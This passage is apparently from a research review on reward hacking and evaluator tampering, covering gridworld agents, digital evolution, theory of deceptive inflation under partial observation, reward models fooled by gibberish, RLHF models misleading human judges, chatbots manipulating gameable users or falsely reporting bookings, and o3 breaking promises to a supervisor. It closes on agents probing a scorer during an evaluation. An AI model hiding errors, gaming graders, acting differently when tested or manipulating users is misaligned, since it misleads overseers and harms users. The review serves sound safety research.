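Other agents have tampered with an evaluator's input when no person was involved. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built grid worlds of at most ten by ten squares. In each world, the agent receives a reward, and a hidden performance score measures what the designers wanted.

In one of these worlds, the agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent is rewarded for the number of tomatoes that look watered. When it steps onto a square containing a bucket, the bucket covers its head and makes every tomato look watered, without watering any of them. The agent then receives the maximum reward for as long as it stays there, but the hidden score counts only the tomatoes that are actually watered.

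Leike and colleagues classify this task as "reward gaming", but describe it as a slightly different form in which the agent modifies its own observation. In this report's terms, it is input tampering, because the evaluator is a fixed rule that counts watered tomatoes in an image, and the rule is applied correctly to a false image.

An agent can learn to use the bucket by trial and error. Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps on each world, using small networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. Rainbow estimates how much future reward follows each possible move. After some accidental visits to the bucket, its estimates for moves in that direction will rise, and it will go there more often. It doesn't have to represent the tomatoes as dry underneath the false image. Across the set of worlds, both kinds of agent learned to obtain the visible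 reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score in the worlds where the reward and the score differ.

Leike and colleagues ask how the agent is supposed to know that the bucket isn't an ingenious solution, like turning on a sprinkler that waters all the tomatoes. The agent could in principle find out by stepping off the square, because a sprinkler would leave the plants wet and the bucket would not. But the reward on the square is the same either way, so an agent that trains only on reward has no incentive to find out which it is.

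Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, later tested four language models in the same world without training them on the task. At each step, the model received the current grid as text, along with its last four observations and actions, and chose a direction to move. The scores below are averages over a total of 100 episodes across five random seeds, with at most 50 steps per episode.

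| Model | Tomatoes really watered (hidden score) | Tomatoes that looked watered (observed reward) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3.64 | 10.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.41 | 13.26 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.78 | 7.78 |

Çağatan and Zhao estimate that the hidden score can reach about 15 and the observed reward about 55. They regard the large gaps between the two for the two GPT models as consistent with exploiting the observation channel. The gaps indicate that these models spent time under the bucket. Qwen3-235B-Instruct has no gap, so the bucket contributed nothing to its reward.

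It is much less clear that any of the models was pursuing the reward. The prompt told them which symbol represented them and which moves they could make, but it didn't mention tomatoes, a goal or a reward. Çağatan and Zhao left these out because the models might have recognised a published test and behaved accordingly. The history in the prompt contained no rewards either. A model could therefore have walked to the bucket because it was the most unusual thing on the grid, and stayed because every plant now had the same symbol. Even GPT-5-mini, which had the largest gap, collected only about a quarter of the estimated maximum.

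In another of the worlds, one square may shut the agent down, and a safe agent doesn't avoid being interrupted. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent safety score there, but when Çağatan and Zhao inspected its behaviour, they found that it had mistaken the square for an item to collect and walked straight into it. This kind of misunderstanding can also look like tampering.

Çağatan and Zhao tested whether the missing goal explained their results, but in a boat-racing world where the usual exploit is gaming. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. They emphasise that this was well below the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without the instruction, and conclude that the prompt isn't the main cause of the failures. Yet that one instruction raised the score by 31 points, which is a good reason for caution about the tomato results, for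 which they report no such comparison. They also trained smaller language models with reinforcement learning on four of the worlds, but not on the tomato world. The tomato experiment therefore provides little evidence that language models represented the evaluator, or that they learned to use the bucket from reward.

### Tampering by evolution

Evolution can produce both kinds of tampering even though it has no foresight. In simulated evolution, a computer copies programs with random changes and keeps the ones that do best, either by a score or in competition for resources. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of surprising results in this field.

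One account comes from Charles Ofria, who studied digital organisms that could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks. He wanted to study how they coped with high mutation rates without letting them evolve to reproduce faster. So he paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed constant at first, but then began to rise.

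Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then reproduced quickly outside it. This amounts to input tampering, because the test applied its rule correctly but the rate it measured no longer reflected the organism's normal rate. The organisms needed only a simple trigger that changed their behaviour in response to the test inputs. Ofria's procedure favoured this trigger, because it deleted the fast mutants that reproduced quickly during the test and kept the ones that didn't.

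Ofria then changed the test so that its inputs came from the same random distribution as the normal ones, but reproduction rates kept rising. The organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their reproduction, but only some of the time. An organism that did so half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, after which it could reproduce faster than its ancestors. It didn't have to detect the test. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that reproduced faster than its ancestors.

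Another account in the collection is a case of reward-function tampering. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code. In some experiments, a program scored well if its output was close to the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One program had deleted the files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when the files were missing. The files were part of the scoring standard, so deleting them changed how the code scored output. By contrast, when GenProg had to repair a sorting program, it produced one that always returned an empty list, which the tests accepted because an empty list isn't out of order. That was gaming, because the tests remained intact and received the program's real output.

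Deleting the files required even less than the trick of Ofria's organisms, which had to spread through many generations. Once the files were gone, every program received a perfect score, so the program that deleted them gained no advantage over the others. Selection didn't have to favour the deletion for it to corrupt every score, and a single random change to the code is enough to explain it.

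## Why does a judge with a partial view reward hidden failures?

The gridworld agents and digital organisms exploited evaluators that followed very simple rules. Lang and colleagues study a more capable judge, a person who knows that their view is incomplete and chooses based on what they think probably happened. They prove that training on this person's choices can still favour hidden failures. They also work out how suspicious the person has to be to avoid rewarding hidden failures in the case of the software assistant that discards its error messages.

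### The return as it looks to the judge

The analysis keeps the usual theory of learning from human comparisons, which was also behind the grasping robot's training, but drops the assumption that the judge sees everything. The agent goes through a sequence of states s. Each state has a reward that reflects what the judge cares about, and the true return G(s) is the sum of these rewards. The judge sees only an observation O(s), such as a log, and several sequences can produce the same observation.

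So the judge has to guess what happened. B(s' | o) stands for the probability that the judge gives to the sequence s' after seeing the observation o. The only requirement is that these probabilities add up to 1, so the judge may be badly wrong. The judge values an observation at the average return of the sequences that might lie behind it, weighted by belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s' | O(s)) × G(s'), summed over all s'

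Suppose a log could mean either that the assistant stopped early, which is worth 1, or that it hid a failure, which is worth −5. If a judge thinks the two are equally likely, the judge values the log at −2, whichever happened.

When the judge compares two pieces of work, the difference in G_obs determines the choice through the same logistic formula as before. Leaving out a constant that sets how noisy the choices are,

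log(P / (1 − P)) = G_obs(s) − G_obs(s')

where P is the probability that the judge prefers s. The training software can estimate P from many comparisons and so recover the difference on the right. But standard software assumes that the judge saw everything, and so it treats this as a difference in true return. With unlimited comparisons it learns G_obs, up to an added constant that makes no difference to which policy is best, and uses it in place of G.

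Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the highest average G_obs, which Lang and colleagues write as J_obs, but the designers wanted the one with the highest average G, written J. Lang and colleagues show that the same problem affects direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model.

### What a policy must do to look better than the best one

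A judge can err in either direction. The overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which a piece of work looks better than it is, and the underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which it looks worse:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

A policy's overestimation and underestimation errors are the averages of these over everything it does. Lang and colleagues define two faults, each relative to some reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher overestimation error and a higher J_obs than the reference. It shows overjustification if it has a lower underestimation error but also a lower J, which means that it gives the judge a fairer impression of its work at the expense of the work itself. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's results, leaving no time to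 plan what to do next.

Their main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. It compares a policy that is optimal by true return but not by appearance with one that is optimal by appearance but not by true return. Relative to the first policy, the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. At most one of the two errors is above zero for any piece of work, so E⁺ − E⁻ always equals G_obs − G. Taking averages over a policy's behaviour gives

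average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J

J_obs minus J equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal policy, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both. A higher overestimation error together with the higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation error together with the lower J is called overjustification.

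This argument works for any two policies, optimal or not, if one looks better and does worse than the other. They could be an earlier and a later version of the same agent. The theorem needs optimality only to guarantee that its two policies meet this condition. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality: compared with the truly optimal policy, the one that looks best must raise the net evaluation error, J_obs − J, by at least as much as it lowers the true return.

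Overestimation is not a fault by itself. Lang and colleagues construct small examples in which the chosen action looks better than it is but is still the best available, and others in which it looks worse than it is and a better one exists. The theorem shows only that when the policy that looks best is not actually the best, the evaluator overestimates it more than an optimal policy, underestimates it less, or both.

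### The installation in numbers

In the worked example, the assistant first installs drivers for a graphics card and then decides what to do about CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. It can stop, install CUDA openly, or install it with the suffix that discards error messages. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point, a working CUDA installation 10 and a failed one −5. The judge also dislikes hidden failures, so each one lowers the score by a further r points. In the table, r is 1 and the judge thinks a log that doesn't mention CUDA has a 50% chance of hiding a failure. Lang and colleagues call this probability p_hide.

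| What the assistant does after installing the drivers | What the log shows | True return | Return as it looks to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Drivers only | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA openly and succeeds | Drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| Installs CUDA openly and fails | Drivers and an error | −4 | −4 |
| Installs CUDA with the suffix and succeeds | Drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| Installs CUDA with the suffix and fails | Drivers only | −5 | −2 |

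Suppose half of all attempts succeed. Open installation then has an average return of 3.5, which the judge estimates correctly. The suffix lowers the true average to 3 but raises the judge's estimate to 4.5, so standard training selects it, which is deceptive inflation. The judge overrates each hidden failure by 3 points, and half the attempts fail, so it overestimates the average return by 1.5 points. This exceeds the 0.5-point loss in true return from the suffix.

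The suffix makes a difference only when the installation fails, so the choice between the two ways of installing depends on how a failure looks. An admitted failure is worth −4 to the judge. A log that shows only the drivers is worth

p_hide × (−4 − r) + (1 − p_hide) × 1 = 1 − p_hide × (5 + r)

This is more than −4, and hiding the failure pays, whenever

p_hide < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. A judge who is 80% sure that a silent log hides a failure still rates the log slightly higher than an honest error message (−3.8 versus −4). This is because the judge sees a 20% chance that the assistant merely stopped, in which case its work is worth 5 points more than an admitted failure.

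The 5 in the threshold is the penalty for a failure. For any failure penalty f and extra penalty r for hiding it, the threshold is f / (f + r), so a judge who punishes failures more harshly has to be more suspicious of silence. If a failure lost 20 points and hiding it lost 1 more, the judge would have to be over 95% sure that silence hid a failure. Raising r lowers the threshold, which falls to one half when f and r are both 5. Raising r works only because the judge suspects the assistant of hiding failures, since the judge can't apply the penalty to a failure it never considers.

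### Too much suspicion

A very suspicious judge causes the opposite fault. If CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten and p_hide is 0.9, the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, which has a true return of 1, compared with an average of −2.5 for installing CUDA openly. But the judge thinks the silent log is probably a cover-up and values it at −4.4. Installing openly looks better, so training selects an assistant that openly attempts an installation that will probably fail. This fault is called overjustification, and here it lowers the true return by 3.5 points.

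However suspicious the judge is, standard training won't select the right policy here, which is to stop. A failed attempt with the suffix leaves the same log as stopping, and a successful one leaves a much better log, so the suffix looks better than stopping as long as success is possible. If the judge is suspicious enough to make the suffix look worse than open installation, training selects open installation.

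The other worked example concerns NumPy, a package for the programming language Python. By default, a successful installation of NumPy prints no message, so to the judge it looks the same as no installation. The assistant can also ask for a long, detailed log, which the judge finds a nuisance. If the judge assumes that silence means success, the assistant that looks best skips the installation, whereas if the judge is distrustful, the assistant that looks best produces the log.

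The trusting case shows that "overjustification" can be a misleading name, because an assistant can meet the definition without showing the judge anything. Skipping the installation formally counts as both deceptive inflation and overjustification. Under the best policy, the judge slightly underrates each successful installation because silence leaves some doubt. An assistant that never installs anything has no successes to underrate, so its underestimation error falls to zero, and its true return falls as well.

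### The experiments

Lang and colleagues checked their calculations with a simulated judge, a program that used fixed beliefs to compute the probability of each choice for all 28 pairs of the eight possible sequences. They trained a reward model, a list with one reward per state, on these probabilities for 113,400 updates. They then used a standard algorithm to calculate the best policy for the learned rewards.

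They varied r and the judge's beliefs while keeping the chance of success at one half. In the CUDA example, the policy switched from suppressing errors to installing openly exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, it matched the prediction in all but four settings, where it chose the detailed log instead of skipping the installation as the theory predicted. They repeated the main comparisons ten times and got the same policy every time.

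This agreement confirms the algebra, but it isn't strong evidence about training in practice. The judge gave exact probabilities instead of a limited number of fallible answers, and the algorithm could compute the best policy outright because the problem has only seven states.

### Where the judge's beliefs end up

The formulas give the rewards the list must contain to fit the judge's choices exactly when the reward for having stopped is set at 0. The true rewards are 10 for a working CUDA installation, −5 for an admitted failure and −6 for a hidden one. With p_hide at 0.5, the fitted rewards are 13, −2 and 0 respectively. A hidden failure gets the same fitted reward as stopping because the judge can't tell the two apart.

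When p_hide is 0.9, the fitted reward for an admitted failure rises to 0.4. That is more than the reward for stopping, so training selects the futile attempt.

The judge's beliefs are therefore now numbers attached to states of the computer, and an algorithm that maximises those numbers exploits the beliefs without representing them. The learned policy is a rule for which command to run next, and it doesn't include the judge or the log. The algorithm that found the policy used a model only of how likely an installation is to succeed.

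The suffix works only because of what the judge believes, but information about those beliefs reached the policy through the reward. The suffix's success therefore doesn't show that the assistant has a model of the judge. The theorem compares only returns and errors, so it can't show whether the assistant has one.

### How far the result reaches

The theorem assumes a judge who computes averages over possible histories and whose choices follow the logistic formula. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but call it optimistic because they expect real judges to cause problems at least as bad. That is plausible, though they don't prove it.

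Some of the difficulty comes from the partial view itself, however well the judge reasons. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can choose *a*, *b* or *c*. The best choice is *c*, but it looks the same as *b* and occasionally turns into *a* by accident. If the judge prefers the shared appearance of *b* and *c*, training selects *b* because it never turns into *a*. If the judge prefers the appearance of *a*, training selects *a*. The judge can't fix this by thinking more carefully or calibrating its suspicion better, because no consistent preference between the two appearances makes *c* the uniquely best choice.

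The model also assumes that the judge's beliefs don't change with the agent's behaviour. When the agent always uses the suffix, every log that shows only the drivers comes from a failed installation, yet the judge still gives a 50% chance that the assistant stopped. A judge who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would put the chance of a hidden failure at 100%. Lang and colleagues prove that for such a judge, J_obs equals J for every policy. The suffix would then get its true average of 3, compared with 3.5 for installing openly, so training would favour installing openly.

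Real judges fall somewhere between these extremes. They may become suspicious of silent logs if they later try to run the software, but not from the logs alone. Finding out how quickly they would notice would take experiments with people, such as those on language models that mislead their judges.

Two further restrictions matter for language models. The theorem guarantees a fault only in policies that are optimal by appearance, and actual training may end long before it reaches one, although it could still find a simple deception before then. The analysis also leaves out agents that report on their own work, even though a chatbot's report is often most of what the judge sees. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely reports that they are growing, but they exclude this case by assuming that the judge's observations depend only on the state of the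 world.

### Modelling the judge's view

Standard training mistakenly treats the judge's choices as if they were about what actually happened. If the designers knew B, they could instead look for a true return G whose average under the judge's beliefs predicts those choices. A judge who rewards a silent log because it probably means success would then teach the system to value success rather than silence. Lang and colleagues tried this with the simulated judge. In the NumPy rows, "trust" is the probability the judge assigns to a silent log meaning a successful installation.

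| Task | Chance of success | Judge's belief | Best policy | Standard training | Training that models the judge's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | p_hide = 0.5 | Install openly | Suppress errors | Suppress errors |
| CUDA | 0.1 | p_hide = 0.9 | Stop | Install openly | Stop |
| NumPy | 0.5 | Trust = 0.9 | Install with default log | Skip | Install with default log |
| NumPy | 0.5 | Trust = 0.1 | Install with default log | Install with detailed log | Install with default log |

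The remedy works in three of the four cases but fails in the most relevant one, where the assistant hides its errors. It fails there because the judge's choices don't contain enough information about G. Bad information about the judge can't be the cause, since the system had exact information about the judge's beliefs.

A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log with or without the suffix. A system learning from the judge's choices can therefore infer only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each is. If the judge thinks they are equally likely, rewards of 10 for each predict exactly the same choices as 0 for a success without the suffix and 20 for a success with it. A system that learns the second pair of rewards will use the suffix every time, and more comparisons of the same kind can't correct it.

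Lang and colleagues call this remaining freedom the ambiguity. It is the set of changes to the return function that could arise from some set of state rewards and that average to zero under the judge's beliefs for every possible observation. In the NumPy example, the only such change is zero, so the judge's choices determine the return function up to a constant, but in the CUDA example there are others. The theory predicts the same ambiguity in the second CUDA row, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result there to luck. They also construct a case in which a return function fits all of the judge's choices, but the optimal policy for that function does even worse than one that only maximises appearances.

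When there is no ambiguity, a small error in B, the model of the judge's beliefs, leads to only a small error in the inferred return. But someone would still have to write B down, which means assigning a probability to every complete history of the environment for every possible observation. People don't form beliefs of that kind, and judges' beliefs would differ.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to make this more realistic. In their version, the judge thinks about a limited number of features, such as whether the robot hand is holding the ball, and the return is the sum of the features' values, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present. A judge who sees the hand in front of the ball and approves may believe that the hand is holding it. If the designers know this, they can credit the approval to holding the ball and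 not to the position of the hand. The judge's choices determine the return if different observations produce beliefs whose linear span includes every combination of features that can occur.

Nobody has a list of the features that a judge uses, but Lang and Forré show that a broader model can replace the true one if it can represent everything the true one can and its own beliefs are varied enough. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large neural network. The work is theoretical, and they call this suggestion preliminary.

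Li and colleagues doubt that designers can specify a judge's beliefs by hand for open-ended tasks in ordinary language, so they try to fill in what the judge can't see. They train a second model, the monitor, to read the full record of what an agent did and point out any deception. A fixed verifier checks each accusation against the record, and the agent loses reward if the verifier confirms it. In the CUDA example with even odds, the suffix raises the apparent return from 3.5 to 4.5, so an average penalty of more than 1 point would outweigh the gain.

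They prove that with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the agent has no incentive to deceive once both models have settled on their best strategies. The guarantee still holds if the verifier's errors are small enough that correct accusations score higher than false ones. In a role-playing task with small language models (4 to 8 billion parameters), they report a 26% improvement over the strongest alternative at reducing deception. The monitor would easily catch the suffix because the command is in the record. It loses that advantage when the record leaves out relevant information, as video from a single camera leaves out depth.

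## Do language models that mislead their judges model them?

A language model can mislead its judge by arguing well for a wrong answer, without hiding a log or blocking a camera. Researchers have trained such models against reward models, simulated users and stand-ins for human readers. These cases differ greatly in how much the model has to represent about its evaluator, and in the simplest one it doesn't have to represent anything.

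### Gibberish that outscores good answers

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write responses but scrambled each one before a reward model scored it, so a fluent response reached the reward model as nonsense. Language models write text as tokens, which are numbered fragments of words. In one version, the researchers used a fixed random shuffle to replace almost every token with another. In the other, they looked up one model's token numbers in a different model's vocabulary, where the same number stands for a different fragment.

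The policy then trained on the scores. It wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the algorithm compared each score with the average for the group:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here R_i is the score of response i, and std(R) is the standard deviation of the eight scores. The algorithm uses A_i much as REINFORCE uses the difference between a reward and its running average. The policy learned about the reward model only through these scores.

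The main target was a reward model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. The test used 100 prompts with eight responses to each.

| Text scored by the reward model | Mean score | Responses scoring above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Trained policy, read with another model's vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% |
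| Trained policy, randomly shuffled | +43.78 | 100% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The winning response repeated strings such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

Random tokens scored badly, and so did the shuffled responses before training, which averaged −18.15, so the reward model doesn't simply favour nonsense. Training produced particular patterns that scored well, some of them very strange. Responses from the vocabulary-swap version averaged above 30 at the full 2,048 tokens, but about 7 when Zhang and colleagues cut them to 1,792. Thinking about what readers like wouldn't lead anyone to such a rule.

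This reward model is a function that turns text into a number, and for some texts the number is far too high. It can therefore be fooled without having any beliefs about the world, such as a belief that the gibberish is a story. The policy didn't need to represent the reward model either, because it could learn from the scores by trial and error. The scrambling also made most of what the policy knew about human readers useless, because the reward model received different words from the ones the policy chose.

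Under the earlier definitions, this is gaming, not input tampering, because the reward model received the whole text and applied a faulty rule to it. Zhang and colleagues designed the procedure to find such failures and switched off the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, so their result doesn't show that ordinary training would end in gibberish.

### Persuasive wrong answers

People reject gibberish, so a wrong answer has to look right to fool them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers look better. Its models, with about 7 billion parameters, are old by now, but the study is still useful because real people judged the results.

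In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for the problem, an average of 34.

Human judgements were too expensive to use throughout training, so the models trained on cheaper substitutes. For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose this rule after a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

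Afterwards, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether the output came from the model before or after training. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

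| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds versus 540), so they weren't putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed reward was the cause.

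After training, the models' arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. Wen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to "predict and hack" these tests, which they hadn't seen in training.

Success with unfamiliar judges is weaker evidence against a habit here than it would normally be, because these judges had much the same weaknesses as the training reward. The two-test rule correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). A program that passes two simple tests will often pass a few more, whoever writes them. So a habit of handling easy cases would explain the result without the model predicting what a particular evaluator would try.

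The code probably became harder to read as a side effect of training that ignored readability. The training reward depended only on running the programs, so it can't have rewarded obscurity itself. The change still looks more like a strategy against the evaluators, because it made them rely on tests instead of following the logic.

A habit could also explain the arguments. If people tend to accept statistics and confident, consistent reasoning, a reward model trained on their choices will score these features highly, and the policy will produce more of them. Other people with the same tendency will then accept the policy's arguments. As with G_obs, the return as it looks to the judge, the reward reflects the judges' weaknesses, and training fits the policy to them.

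Wen and colleagues also looked for signs of misleading programs in the model's internal activity. They used a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. On their own model, the method did little better than chance. This would be expected if the model had no internal representation that its programs were wrong, but the method could also have missed one.

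### Different behaviour for different users

A policy that has learned only what works on the average judge should treat all judges alike. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on positive and negative ratings from simulated users it talked with, and the resulting model treated users differently. In one task, users asked for advice about harmful habits. Some, whom the researchers called "gameable", gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged the habit, while the rest preferred sound advice.

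Each conversation began with background about the user, written by another language model. The background implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that other users made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

An example with invented numbers shows why training favours chatbots that encourage only gameable users. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and that encouragement earns 1 from them and 0 from anyone else, while sound advice earns the reverse. A chatbot that always gives sound advice earns an average of 0.98, one that always encourages earns 0.02, and one that tells the users apart and responds accordingly earns 1. Telling them apart adds only 0.02 to the average reward from always giving sound advice. But in conversations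 with gameable users, encouragement raises the reward from 0 to 1, so training strongly favours it there.

To earn the full reward, the chatbot must have some information about which kind of user it is talking to. This information is a representation of the judge, because the user also supplies the rating. The representation may be very coarse, distinguishing only two kinds of background and linking each to a style of reply. The chatbot doesn't have to represent what the user believes, or even that the user gives ratings. Ofria's digital organisms made a similar distinction when they stopped reproducing in response to the test inputs.

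Williams and colleagues compare the behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently. They also found that the chatbot still targeted gameable users when the background didn't describe them as gullible. Any cue that reliably accompanied the ratings could act as the trigger. So the chatbot didn't need to reason that gullible people would be easier to win over, although it may have done so when the background described users that way.

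Another of their tasks looks more like deception about a fact. A user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. As with the assistant that hid its error messages, a fixed habit is enough to mislead users, because none of them can see the error.

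The researchers then used another model to identify harmful conversations and removed them from the training data. The chatbot no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to discourage users from making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at the destination. It learned this subtler behaviour by training on data from which the filter had removed the lies but often not the discouragement, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot had worked out what the filter would miss.

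Williams and colleagues also asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to write out private reasoning before it replied. The reasoning often showed a willingness to manipulate users, but almost always for their supposed benefit. The model even misread the user's background when this helped justify the reply. It hadn't written such reasoning during training, and the researchers suspect that much of it rationalised behaviour that training had already made likely, so they don't treat it as proof that the model intended to manipulate users.

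This kind of training is also limited in how detailed a model of the judge it can favour. A language model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can only exploit weaknesses that are common among annotators. It can learn more about people who rate their own conversations with it, because they reveal things about themselves as they talk.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

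Researchers can test more directly whether a language model models its overseer by changing what it believes about its grader, without giving it new rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with language models from OpenAI and elsewhere in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that it represents its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to identify because it behaves like one that follows its developers' wishes whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

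Stating the grader's preference in the prompt may not show whether a model would normally follow it, because the model may treat the prompt as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and wrote code in the user's preferred style. The researchers therefore trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that presented a false claim about the grader as true. The documents described what the grader rewarded but not how any AI system responded, so a model couldn't copy the behaviour from them. The training only taught the models to predict the text, with no reward for following the grader.

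Another problem was that a model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. Similarly, in an early version of the experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

To avoid this, Højmark and colleagues gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences. They then trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences reversed, and measured the difference:

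gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

R is how often the model shows a behaviour f. In the first term, the grader G prefers f and the other authority D prefers its opposite. In the second term, their preferences are swapped. A positive gap means the model shows f more often when the grader prefers it than when D does.

The researchers checked the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please a different authority (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority for each model. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training rather than the method, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

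They then tested intermediate versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run meant to improve capability, with no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish the work without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
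|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change in documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early version and about 68 for the late one. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. The gaps in the grader's favour on neutral matters of coding style also tended to grow during training, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less.

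The late version must have represented something about what the grader rewards, and its behaviour depended on that representation. A fixed habit of breaking promises can't explain these results, because both copies of the late version started with the same habits and neither had been rewarded for acting on the new documents. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later versions had absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, but found that these explanations didn't account for the change.

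The experiment changed what the grader rewarded, but not what it could observe or what information it had. The results are therefore evidence that o3 modeled what the evaluator would approve, but they don't show whether it could also predict what the evaluator would believe. o3 also misled the supervisor rather than the grader, and gave the grader what the documents said it rewarded. Modeling the grader could help a system fool it, but this task didn't require fooling the grader.

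Cheating doesn't always depend on modelling the judge, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work. A system might skip difficult software tests out of a narrow habit, without reasoning about how anyone scores it. The researchers measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. On one coding style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, up from 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15, so beliefs about the grader affected it much less.

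### Agents that investigated their scorer

The clearest signs that language models model their overseers in detail come from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined what the agents did and wrote. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part, and found that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

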